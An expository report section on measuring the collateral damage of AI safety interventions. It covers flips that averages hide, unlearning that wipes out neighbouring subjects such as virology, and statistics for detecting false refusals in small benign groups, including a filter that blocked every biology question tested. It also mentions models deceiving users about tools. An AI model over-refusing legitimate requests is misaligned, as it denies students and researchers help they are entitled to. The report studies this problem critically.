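Suppose that an edit loses 300 right answers and gains 290 on a test of 10,000 questions. Accuracy falls by only 0.1 points, although 590 questions, or 5.9%, now have a different mark. Now suppose that 200 of the losses are in one subject with 500 questions, and that this subject has no gains. (The numbers are invented.)

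| | Questions | Right answers lost | Right answers gained | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subject | 500 | 200 | 0 | −40 points |
| All other subjects | 9,500 | 100 | 290 | +2 points |
| Whole test | 10,000 | 300 | 290 | −0.1 points |

Averaging over the whole test would by itself have reduced the subject's 40-point loss to a two-point drop, which a careful tester might have investigated. Gains in other subjects cancel almost all of that drop.

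Researchers call a changed mark a flip. Counting flips shows that the edit changed much more than the average suggests, but not which subjects it harmed. If the 590 flips were spread evenly, a 500-question subject would lose about 15 right answers and gain about 14 or 15, and nobody studying it would be noticeably worse off. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of compressing a small decision-making model, treats accuracy as a weaker signal than flips because gains and losses can cancel out. It reports flips separately for different groups of test items.

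### What compressed models forget

The best early evidence on flips comes from compression, which makes a model cheaper to run. Quantization stores the model's weights less precisely, and pruning sets some of them to zero. Compression is only an analogy for safety interventions, but it is a useful one because developers also want a compressed model to behave as it did before, and they usually check this with average accuracy.

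*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared five Llama 2 and Yi chat models with quantized copies. One 8-bit copy of Yi-6B had the same MMLU accuracy as the original to two decimal places, but 3.62% of its answers had flipped between right and wrong. One 4-bit copy of Llama2-13B lost only 0.14 percentage points of accuracy, but 6.49% of its answers flipped. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so more than 900 answers flipped for a net loss of about 20 right answers.

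The gains closely match the losses, even though a random change of answer should do more harm than good, because an MMLU question has one right option and three wrong ones. Dutta and colleagues found that the model's margin, the gap in probability between its first and second choices, explains the match. Compression is more likely to change an answer with a small margin, and models tend to have smaller margins when they are wrong.

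In that compressed copy of Llama2-13B, the losses and gains almost cancelled out. The original model answered 53.5% of the questions correctly, and compression made 6.1% of those answers wrong, a loss of about 3.3% of the whole test. Compression also changed 14.4% of the wrong answers, or 6.7% of the test. Nearly half of these changes landed on the right option, compared with the third expected by chance, for a gain of about 3.2% of the test.

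Flips don't always mean that an individual model writes worse answers. Dutta and colleagues argue that models with many flips write noticeably worse text, and one 4-bit copy of Llama2-70B did fall from 7.35 to 6.39 out of 10 on the second turn of MT-Bench, a conversation test. But a 4-bit copy of Llama2-13B rose from 7.02 to 7.36 on the first turn.

Later work supports the view that compression acts much like random noise. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) examined how 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 models chose the next word or word fragment. Where the original model's margin was small, the changes reduced it about as often as they increased it (the median share of reductions was 50.4%). The number of changed choices closely followed total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities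 of all possible next choices. Felicio notes that two compression methods can change the same number of decisions but do different amounts of harm.

The analogy with random noise is weakest for unlearning, because unlearning deliberately pushes the model's answers on one subject towards failure, while noise doesn't target any subject. There is therefore little reason to expect gains to balance losses on questions near that subject.

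Even compression harms some subjects more than others. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues trained 30 networks at each level of pruning and compared their accuracy on each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They counted the classes whose accuracy changed by significantly more or less than overall accuracy did.

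| Change to the network | Overall accuracy | Classes with a significantly different change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46% | 68 |
| 50% of weights removed | 75.87% | 170 |
| 90% of weights removed | 72.60% | 637 |
| 16-bit weights | 76.65% | 58 |
| 8-bit weights and calculations | 76.46% | 119 |

At a 5% significance level, about 50 of 1,000 classes would show a significant change by chance, so light pruning and 16-bit weights show little or no uneven harm. With half the weights removed, more than three times that many classes did, although overall accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Some classes did better than average and others worse, but the average loss was much larger than the average gain.

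The photographs most affected were often hard for people too. In a study with 85 participants, 44% of these photographs required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the rest. A fifth of the affected photographs had wrong or inadequate labels, so some of the apparent losses may not have been real mistakes.

### Unlearning and neighbouring subjects

Unlearning studies have found concentrated losses in the subjects closest to the removed knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced a widely used set of questions for measuring hazardous knowledge, along with an unlearning method called CUT, a forerunner of the better-known RMU. CUT adjusts the weights to reduce a sum of two errors:

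loss = forget loss + *α* × retain loss

Researchers applied an unlearning method to Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. The method's forget loss falls as the model's activations on hazardous text move towards those of a model told it is a novice. Its retain loss keeps activations on other text close to the original ones. The researchers reported accuracy on related MMLU subjects as well as the MMLU average.

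| Questions | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology (a target) | 65.5% | 29.3% | 76.3% | 30.9% |
| Hazardous cybersecurity (a target) | 42.9% | 24.9% | 45.8% | 29.2% |
| Virology | 52.4% | 22.9% | 56.6% | 27.7% |
| Computer security | 63.0% | 50.0% | 84.0% | 46.0% |
| College computer science | 50.0% | 47.0% | 67.0% | 52.0% |
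| College biology | 65.3% | 64.6% | 88.2% | 81.9% |
| All of MMLU | 58.5% | 57.0% | 72.9% | 69.0% |

After this edit, Zephyr's MMLU average fell by only 1.5 points, but its virology score fell by 29.5 points, to no better than guessing. Virology supplies 166 of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions, so its fall lowers the average by only about 0.35 points. Computer security, with 100 questions, accounts for another 0.1. The edit also lowered scores in other subjects, which account for the remaining point or so of the average loss.

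Some loss in virology may be acceptable when removing knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. But according to the paper, the method removed too much, including introductory virology. The cause was probably the choice of text used to preserve the model's other knowledge. The researchers had collected harmless biology papers for this purpose, but used Wikipedia articles instead because unlearning worked better with text that was quite different from the hazardous material. Ronchetti describes this weakness of generic text.

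An appendix repeated the experiment with harmless subjects as the targets, which removes the question of whether the neighbouring knowledge was dangerous too.

| Subject removed from Zephyr-7B | Accuracy on that subject | Neighbouring subject | Accuracy on the neighbour | All of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 38.8% to 22.2% | Mathematics | 34.6% to 33.5% | 58.6% to 56.6% |
| Economics | 60.2% to 29.0% | Econometrics | 45.6% to 36.8% | 58.6% to 56.1% |
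| Law | 56.7% to 22.9% | Jurisprudence | 71.3% to 32.4% | 58.6% to 50.8% |

Removing law destroyed most of the model's ability in jurisprudence, but removing physics lowered its mathematics score by only about one point. The model was already weak at mathematics, so that score could have fallen at most about ten points before reaching chance. The MMLU averages include the subjects that the researchers meant to remove, so part of each drop was intended.

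Multiple-choice questions can also miss damage that appears when the model has to write an answer. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) had a model write harmless questions about keywords from the removed text. They discarded questions that the removed text could answer, then had another model grade the tested model's answers from 1 to 10. The table gives the share of these questions whose answers received the lowest grade after unlearning, when none had received it before.

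| Unlearning method | MMLU before | MMLU after | Neighbouring questions with the lowest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 58.5% | 57.4% | 45.7% |
| LLMU | 53.5% | 51.2% | 38.5% |
| GAKL | 53.5% | 51.6% | 75.2% |
| NPOGD | 53.5% | 53.6% | 31.7% |

NPOGD slightly improved the MMLU score, but the model gave useless answers to almost a third of the neighbouring questions. After RMU, which targeted hazardous biology, the model could no longer coherently explain, for example, how virology relates to other sciences.

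The change of format might explain part of the gap, since choosing a letter is easier than writing a paragraph. But it can't explain most of RMU's gap, because the RMU model's score on MT-Bench, which also requires written answers, fell only from 7.26 to 6.96. LLMU's MT-Bench score fell from 6.70 to 5.08, so its damage was more general.

In the same paper, 98.7% of a selected set of test questions got the lowest grade after RMU. Ko and colleagues found these questions by training a model to search for failures and keeping the questions that produced them. The figure therefore shows that such failures exist and are not limited to the obvious keywords, but it does not estimate how often users would encounter them.

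They also tried to repair the LLMU model by training it on the questions it had failed. One version fixed all the neighbouring questions but brought back harmful answers to 10% of the dangerous prompts, and another brought them back for 90%. When they added the failed questions to the retained text and repeated the unlearning, the model stayed safe. However, the share of neighbouring questions with the lowest grade, which started at 38.5%, was 8.1%, 65.2% and 27.6% after the three successive rounds.

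*What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found the same pattern with a different measurement. It compared answers before and after unlearning and found larger changes for retained examples whose activations were closer to those of the removed material. It proposes giving these examples more weight during training. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) looks for similar losses in models that handle images as well as text, where a harmless example may share either its image content or its form of question with something the model was meant to forget.

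### When the damage is small or widely spread

*FALCON* (2025) reports an unlearning method that cut Yi-6B-Chat's accuracy on the hazardous questions from 51.0% to 28.3%, while its MMLU average fell only from 61.9% to 60.3%. Among 11 humanities subjects, the largest falls were 4.9 points in logical fallacies and 3.5 in moral scenarios, and four subjects improved. Most of these changes are within the margins of error. These results are good evidence that the method did not accidentally do serious damage to an unrelated part of the model. They provide little evidence about how it affects biologists' use of the model, because history and philosophy are far from the removed material.

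*PreUnlearn* provides the clearest evidence of widespread damage. The researchers divided Wikipedia passages into ten topics and built 100 sets of 50 passages. They used three algorithms to unlearn each set from two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, then measured the damage on the forgotten passages, on other passages about the same topic, and on passages about different topics.

In every combination of model and algorithm, the average damage was greatest on the forgotten passages and smallest on passages about different topics. But the damage did extend to other topics. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the passages for Llama with gradient ascent.

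| Questions about | Before | After | Fall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forgotten passages | 61.4% | 52.1% | 9.3 |
| Other passages on the same topic | 57.9% | 54.3% | 3.6 |
| Passages on different topics | 59.0% | 56.2% | 2.9 |

Performance on the same topic fell only slightly more than on the others, so an average over all topics would fairly represent this edit's effect. This may be because plain gradient ascent has no retain loss to protect anything. A method that protects distant text well but nearby text poorly should produce a larger gap between the two, as CUT did with Wikipedia articles and virology.

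The other two algorithms did much less damage to other knowledge, but they also removed less of the text the models were meant to forget. Perplexity rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. Gradient ascent multiplied Llama's perplexity on the passages to be forgotten by 5.2, while the other two algorithms multiplied it by between 1.05 and 1.65 across both models. Removing so little may partly explain why they did less damage to other knowledge.

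The averages in PreUnlearn also hide differences between topics. Removing some topics caused wider damage than removing others, and some topics were more easily damaged, whichever topic the researchers removed. So a developer can't assume that an edit with mild side effects when removing one topic will be as mild when removing another.

These studies do not show how often edits cause concentrated harm, partly because they tested different kinds of subjects. Ko and colleagues wrote questions on topics close to the removed knowledge, where losses were most likely, while the humanities scores come from subjects where losses were unlikely. Other papers use tests that cannot show whether losses are concentrated. *ICCU* (2026), for example, checks an unlearning method for collateral damage with MMLU questions pooled across all 57 subjects. The evidence so far suggests that unlearning causes some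 loss in the nearest subjects whenever it removes much knowledge, but the loss ranges from about one point in mathematics after physics is removed to 39 points in jurisprudence after law is removed.

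## How to measure harm to a small benign group

If a tester suspects that an intervention has harmed a particular group, a few dozen prompts from that group are usually enough to confirm serious damage. Finding the same damage with random prompts can take thousands of them. It is harder to find groups that nobody thought to list, or to measure refusals that are rarer than the scoring program's mistakes.

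### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose a model refuses a share *p* of a group's legitimate requests, and a tester sends it *n* independent legitimate prompts from that group. The chance of seeing no refusals is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. So a tester who sees no refusals in *n* prompts can be 95% confident that the true refusal rate is at most about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Gao's minimum numbers of benign cases come from the same formula.

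The table shows how many prompts are needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one refusal, assuming the group makes up 0.5% of requests and the model refuses no requests from outside it.

| Share of the group's requests refused | Prompts from the group | Random prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 598 |
| 50% | 5 | 1,197 |
| 10% | 29 | 5,990 |
| 1% | 299 | about 59,900 |

In the top row, the tester needs about 600 random prompts for a 95% chance of including at least one from the group. If the model refuses that prompt, the tester still can't tell whether the refusal is an isolated mistake or the model refuses the whole group.

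To show that the group's refusal rate is below 1%, the tester needs to run about 300 prompts from the group and get no refusals. A random sample would need about 60,000 prompts to include that many from the group. If one prompt is refused, the upper bound on the group's refusal rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of the group's prompts tested, and the tester would then need about 470 of them.

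Detecting severe harm takes far fewer test questions than detecting mild harm. In a June 2026 test, Claude Fable 5's filter blocked all 15 biology questions. If those questions were a random sample of the subject, the true block rate was at least 82%, with 95% confidence. But one person chose the questions, and they may not represent the subject, which is a bigger source of doubt than the small sample size.

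The prompts also have to be independent. Thirty rewordings of each of ten questions don't count as 300 prompts, because a filter that blocks one version will probably block the others.

### Sampling by group

Stratified sampling fixes the number of prompts from each group in advance, so that even a small group has enough to measure its false-refusal rate, *F_g*, reliably. The tester then calculates the overall rate for real traffic as Σ *w_g* × *F_g*, where *w_g* is each group's share of benign requests.

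Suppose biology questions make up 0.5% of traffic, and a tester sends a model 300 benign biology questions and 300 other benign requests. The model refuses 150 of the biology questions and three of the others. The plain average refusal rate is 25.5%, which is far too high an estimate for overall traffic because biology makes up half the test. Weighting each group's refusal rate by its share of traffic gives 0.005 × 50% + 0.995 × 1%, or about 1.2%.

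| | 600 random prompts | 300 biology, 300 other |
|---|---|---|
| Biology questions in the sample | about 3 | 300 |
| 95% margin of error for biology | too wide to be useful | ±5.7 points |
| 95% margin of error for all traffic | ±0.9 points | ±1.1 points |

The overall estimate becomes slightly less precise, but the tester can now measure biology.

The weights have to come from real traffic, which developers can sample directly. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI for *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took conversations from an earlier model's traffic, removed the last reply and had a new model write a replacement. A grading model then labelled the new replies. The method predicted how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur after release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports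 a median error of a factor of 1.5, though the largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21.

Those 20 kinds cover disallowed content and misaligned actions, such as deceiving the user about tools, but not false refusals. However, OpenAI says the technique could measure any property of a deployed model, so a developer could use it to compare refusals by subject before and after an intervention. It can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages, but a complete block on a subject that makes up one in 10,000 messages would be 20 times as common as that.

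Even real traffic can leave groups out. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, developers' own programs, temporary chats, conversations with attachments, and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data, so a virologist who works through a company account would not appear in the sample. Past traffic also undercounts any group whose members left because an earlier filter kept blocking them.

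### Finding groups nobody listed

Sampling by group can't protect a group that is missing from the list. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) call this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. The term refers to data that contains unrecognised subsets, on which a model may do badly without anyone noticing.

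One clear example is a model that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors treat the condition with a tube called a chest drain, and 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had one.

| Collapsed lungs in the test set | AUROC | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | – |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 | 0.60 |

The model had probably learned in part to recognise the tube. It did worst on untreated patients, who are in the most danger. The dataset's labels recorded the disease but not the tube, so the standard test could not separate treated from untreated patients.

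Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of finding such groups. In one, an expert lists the subgroups beforehand and labels the test cases. This worked for a hip-fracture model with an AUROC of 0.994, which caught 98% of all fractures but only 90% of subtle ones. There were 38 subtle fractures, so the 90% figure reflects about four misses. The expert's list can also omit an important group.

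Another way is to read through the model's mistakes and look for a pattern. A radiologist found the chest-drain problem this way, after noticing how many of the missed cases had no drain. The method depends on the reviewer spotting the pattern, which is hardest when the group is rare.

They also used clustering, in which a program groups cases with similar activations inside the model. A person then examines the clusters with unusually high error rates. On the chest X-rays, 84% of the cases in the low-error cluster had drains, compared with 17% in the high-error cluster. On X-rays of bones and joints, the clusters barely separated the known subgroups. For example, metal hardware appeared in 26% of the cases in one cluster and 29% in the other.

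*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes a deeper limitation of clustering. A network learns during training to ignore details that don't matter for its task, so its activations may not separate the cases that share such a detail. If that detail causes the errors, the clusters won't reveal it. A safety tester can partly avoid this by clustering prompts with a different model from the one under test.

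Researchers now use similar methods on language models. *ProbeLLM* (2026) describes a system that writes questions to expose a model's errors and clusters the failures. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) tests whether automatic methods can rediscover groups already known to cause errors. In one of these methods, a language model looks for what distinguishes the questions the tested model got wrong from those it got right. Both sets are needed because a feature shared by all the failures may be just as common among the successes.

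People can also help sort errors into groups. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) had a program choose which errors to show an annotator, who said whether they belonged to the same group. On several groups of errors in detecting toxic comments, the best methods sorted the errors about as well with 2% to 10% of the group labels as with all of them.

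A tester can find what a safety intervention changed by comparing the model before and after it. *BehaviorBox* (2025) describes a method that suits this comparison, which finds groups of text on which two models perform differently. A simpler approach is to collect the benign prompts that the original model answered and the changed model refused, then cluster them.

A large cluster of refusals doesn't prove that a group has a high refusal rate. Many refused prompts may be about programming only because people ask so many programming questions. The tester has to describe the suspected group, collect new prompts that fit the description and measure the refusal rate on those. Reusing the old prompts would overestimate the rate, because the tester chose the group after seeing that many of those prompts were refused.

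### When many groups produce false findings

The more groups a tester checks, the more likely one is to look harmed by chance. MMLU covers 57 subjects. If an intervention has no effect and the tester checks each subject at the 5% significance level, about three will show a significant change (57 × 0.05 = 2.85). If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is 95%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. The significance level for each subject becomes 0.05/57, or about 0.09%. The chance of any false finding across the 57 tests is then at most the sum of their separate chances, which is 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

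Large losses easily pass this stricter test. If we treat Zephyr-7B's runs before and after unlearning as separate samples, a change as large as its 29.5-point fall in virology would occur by chance less than once in a million times. Its 13-point fall in computer security would not be significant even at the uncorrected 5% level. Both runs used the same questions, so a test that counts how many answers changed from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, could detect a smaller loss.

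With the correction, a tester also needs more prompts to show that refusals are rare: about 700 per subject with no refusals, instead of 300, to be 95% confident that all 57 refusal rates are below 1%. That is about 40,000 prompts in total. A tester can use fewer by screening every subject at the 5% level, then retesting the flagged ones at the same level on new prompts. If the intervention did nothing, an average of only about 0.14 subjects would be falsely flagged in both rounds.

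Williams and colleagues used a similar correction when they looked for new kinds of misalignment in about 700,000 turns of ChatGPT traffic. They allowed for up to ten unknown kinds and assumed that their audit would notice any kind that appeared at least ten times. Under these assumptions, they could rule out new kinds that occur in 0.00286% of turns or more. The rule of three gives a limit of 0.00043% for a single kind that the audit would notice after one appearance, so the two assumptions made the limit almost seven times higher.

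### When the judge makes more mistakes than the model

To label thousands of answers, testers usually rely on a judge, which is a program or model that marks each answer as a refusal or not. When refusals are rare, the judge's false alarms can outnumber the real refusals.

Suppose a model refuses 0.4% of benign requests. The judge catches 90% of the refusals and wrongly flags 1% of the other answers.

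| In 10,000 answers | Real refusals | Other answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the judge | 36 | about 100 | about 136 |
| Not flagged | 4 | about 9,860 | about 9,864 |

The judge's measured refusal rate is about 1.4%, more than three times the true rate of 0.4%, and about three-quarters of its flags are wrong. If an intervention doubled the true rate to 0.8%, the measured rate would rise only to about 1.7%.

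If the judge's error rates are known, a formula by Rogan and Gladen from 1978 removes the bias. With *s* as the share of real refusals the judge catches and *f* as the share of other answers it wrongly flags,

corrected rate = (reported rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

The corrected rate here is (1.36% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), or about 0.4%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2025) recommends reporting this correction with a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in *s* and *f*.

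For rare refusals, that uncertainty is usually too large. The corrected rate would fall below zero if *f* were 1.4% instead of 1%, and would be almost 1% if *f* were 0.5%. Under Lee and colleagues' variance formula, estimating *f* from 300 hand-labelled answers leaves a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, which is more than the rate being measured. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 points would take about 12,000 labels.

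In practice, the correction can produce impossible rates. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of the four corrected rates for one film catalogue were negative, because one error rate was estimated from three labelled examples. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction also becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because *s* − *f* is then small.

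Having people check everything the judge flags is often less work. In the example, they would read 136 answers and confirm 36 refusals. Dividing 36 by the judge's 90% recall gives 40, the true number. The tester still needs a good estimate of recall, but no longer needs *f*.

Without that estimate, a low count may mean only that the judge misses most cases. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that caught about a fifth of the known types of fault in a system handling customer transactions. The judge reported no faults in one set of conversations. The paper concludes that a rate near zero from such a judge is weak evidence about the true rate.

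Published checks on refusal judges often use balanced samples, which make precision look better than it would be in real use. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". On a sample of 80 refusals and 80 other answers, this method had 97.9% precision and 57.5% recall. It wrongly flagged one of the 80 other answers, or 1.25%. With the same error rates on traffic with 0.4% refusals, its precision would be about 16%. This estimate is very rough because it depends on a single wrongly flagged answer.

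The definition of a refusal also affects the measurement. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, validated a judge for responses to harmful requests on 60 refusals and 60 compliant answers, and it was right 98% of the time. On harmless prompts that looked risky, it agreed with people much less, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.48 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The judge counted vague alternatives and partial refusals as compliance. When Kim and Kim changed the judge's instructions to require a real answer to the request, kappa rose to 0.81. WildGuard, a widely used classifier, scored 0.60.

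A judge's errors can also differ between models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a search for refusal phrases with a more careful judge.

| Model | Refusals by phrase search | Refusals by the careful judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 32.8% | 20.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.0% | 11.5% |

Searching for refusal phrases made the gap between GPT-5 mini and Opus 5 almost three times as large. GPT-5 mini often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered, while Opus 5 refused in conversational language that the search missed.

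An intervention can change a model's style, so the judge's errors may not cancel out in a before-and-after comparison. In the check by Khan and colleagues, a search for refusal phrases agreed with a separate judge on 78% of answers overall. Agreement fell to 60% and then 50% at the two strongest levels of steering, where the model often repeated itself meaninglessly. The search counted these useless answers as non-refusals because they contained no refusal phrases. Testers therefore need to validate the judge on answers from the changed model, and separately on any group whose results they report.

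### Importance sampling for rare outputs

A model can answer a question 9,999 times and refuse it once, because its word choice is partly random. Measuring such a small chance by repetition would take tens of thousands of answers per prompt. Importance sampling needs fewer because it draws answers from a different model that produces the rare output more often, then corrects for the difference between the two models.

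Let *p*(*x*) be the chance that the original model gives answer *x*, and *q*(*x*) the chance that the other model does. Set *h*(*x*) to 1 if the answer has the rare property and 0 otherwise. After sampling *k* answers from the other model,

estimated chance = (1/*k*) × Σ *h*(*x*) × *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)

Suppose the original model produces an answer with probability 0.0001 and the other model produces it with probability 0.2. In 500 samples from the other model, the answer appears about 100 times. We weight each appearance by 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001. With 500 samples from the original model, we would have only a 5% chance of seeing the answer. Reweighting a stratified sample applies the same correction to prompts instead of answers.

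Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used this method to measure how often safety-trained models give harmful answers. They made the second model by steering the first away from refusal, then adjusted it to stay close enough to the original for the weights to be reliable. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000.

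Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When the model was sampled randomly 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. Rewording a request without trying to trick the model could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

Angell and colleagues developed the method for harmful outputs. To extend it to false refusals, the tester would steer the second model towards refusal and use the same formula. The method needs access to the model's weights and still relies on a judge. It could also underestimate the rate if the steered model almost never produces the kind of refusal the original model gives.

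Importance sampling would add little for the worst cases in this report. If every question a biology student asks sets off a filter, trying each question once would reveal the problem. Importance sampling is more useful for rare, random refusals spread over many prompts, especially in long tasks, where one refusal can waste hours of work.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) searched for prompts that cause extremely long or repetitive answers, using a method that doesn't need access to the model's weights. The method raises the severity threshold in steps and multiplies the chances of passing each step given the one before, so three steps with a 10% chance each give 0.1%. It needed as few as 200 evaluations, but the prompts came from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary. Eshra and colleagues warn that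 the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use, so the method can't show how often biology students get refusals.

### What better measurement costs

Testing 57 subjects with 300 prompts each takes about 17,000 prompts. A company that serves millions of users can afford to run them, but labelling the answers by hand is expensive. A developer can start with about 30 prompts per subject and spend the rest of the budget on subjects that look harmed. If a subject's refusal rate is 10% or more, 30 prompts give about a 95% chance of seeing at least one refusal.

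Private traffic is a harder constraint because outside testers can't see it. Williams and colleagues tried their method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat as a public substitute. The method's predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 with recent OpenAI traffic. That is close enough for a rough check, but WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024 and comes from people who accepted free access in exchange for publishing their chats. Its users may include few working virologists. Developers could publish each subject's approximate share of traffic, which would let outsiders reweight their tests without seeing any conversations.

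Publishing results by group could also help people who want to misuse a model, because a table of recall by subject would show them where the filter misses the largest share of harmful requests. False-refusal rates are less sensitive, since anyone can estimate them by sending harmless questions, as the June test of Fable 5 did. But a very low rate on a narrow topic might suggest that the filter is lenient there. A reasonable compromise is to publish false-refusal rates for broad subjects, such as school biology and clinical medicine, and share recall by subject and any finer breakdowns only with trusted auditors. Developers should also combine very small groups, so that a published rate doesn't reveal what one organisation was asking.

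### What a report should state

| What to state | Hidden damage it can expose |
|---|---|
| Recall and false-positive rate at the threshold in use | Poor performance there despite a high AUROC |
| The base rate of harmful requests, and precision at that rate | Mostly false alarms in real traffic |
| Each group's false-refusal rate, number of prompts and upper bound | Blocks on one group that a pooled rate dilutes |
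| Each group's share of traffic, and the reweighted total | Damage that a test with too few of a group's prompts understates |
| How the tester searched for unlisted groups, how many groups were tested, and the correction used | Harm to groups missing from the list, without false findings |
| Right answers lost and gained in each group | Losses that gains elsewhere cancel out |
| How many tasks were blocked, and how each was scored | Refusals that testers dropped or credited to a fallback model |
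| The judge's recall and false-flag rate on answers from the changed model | Refusals and useless answers that the judge misses |
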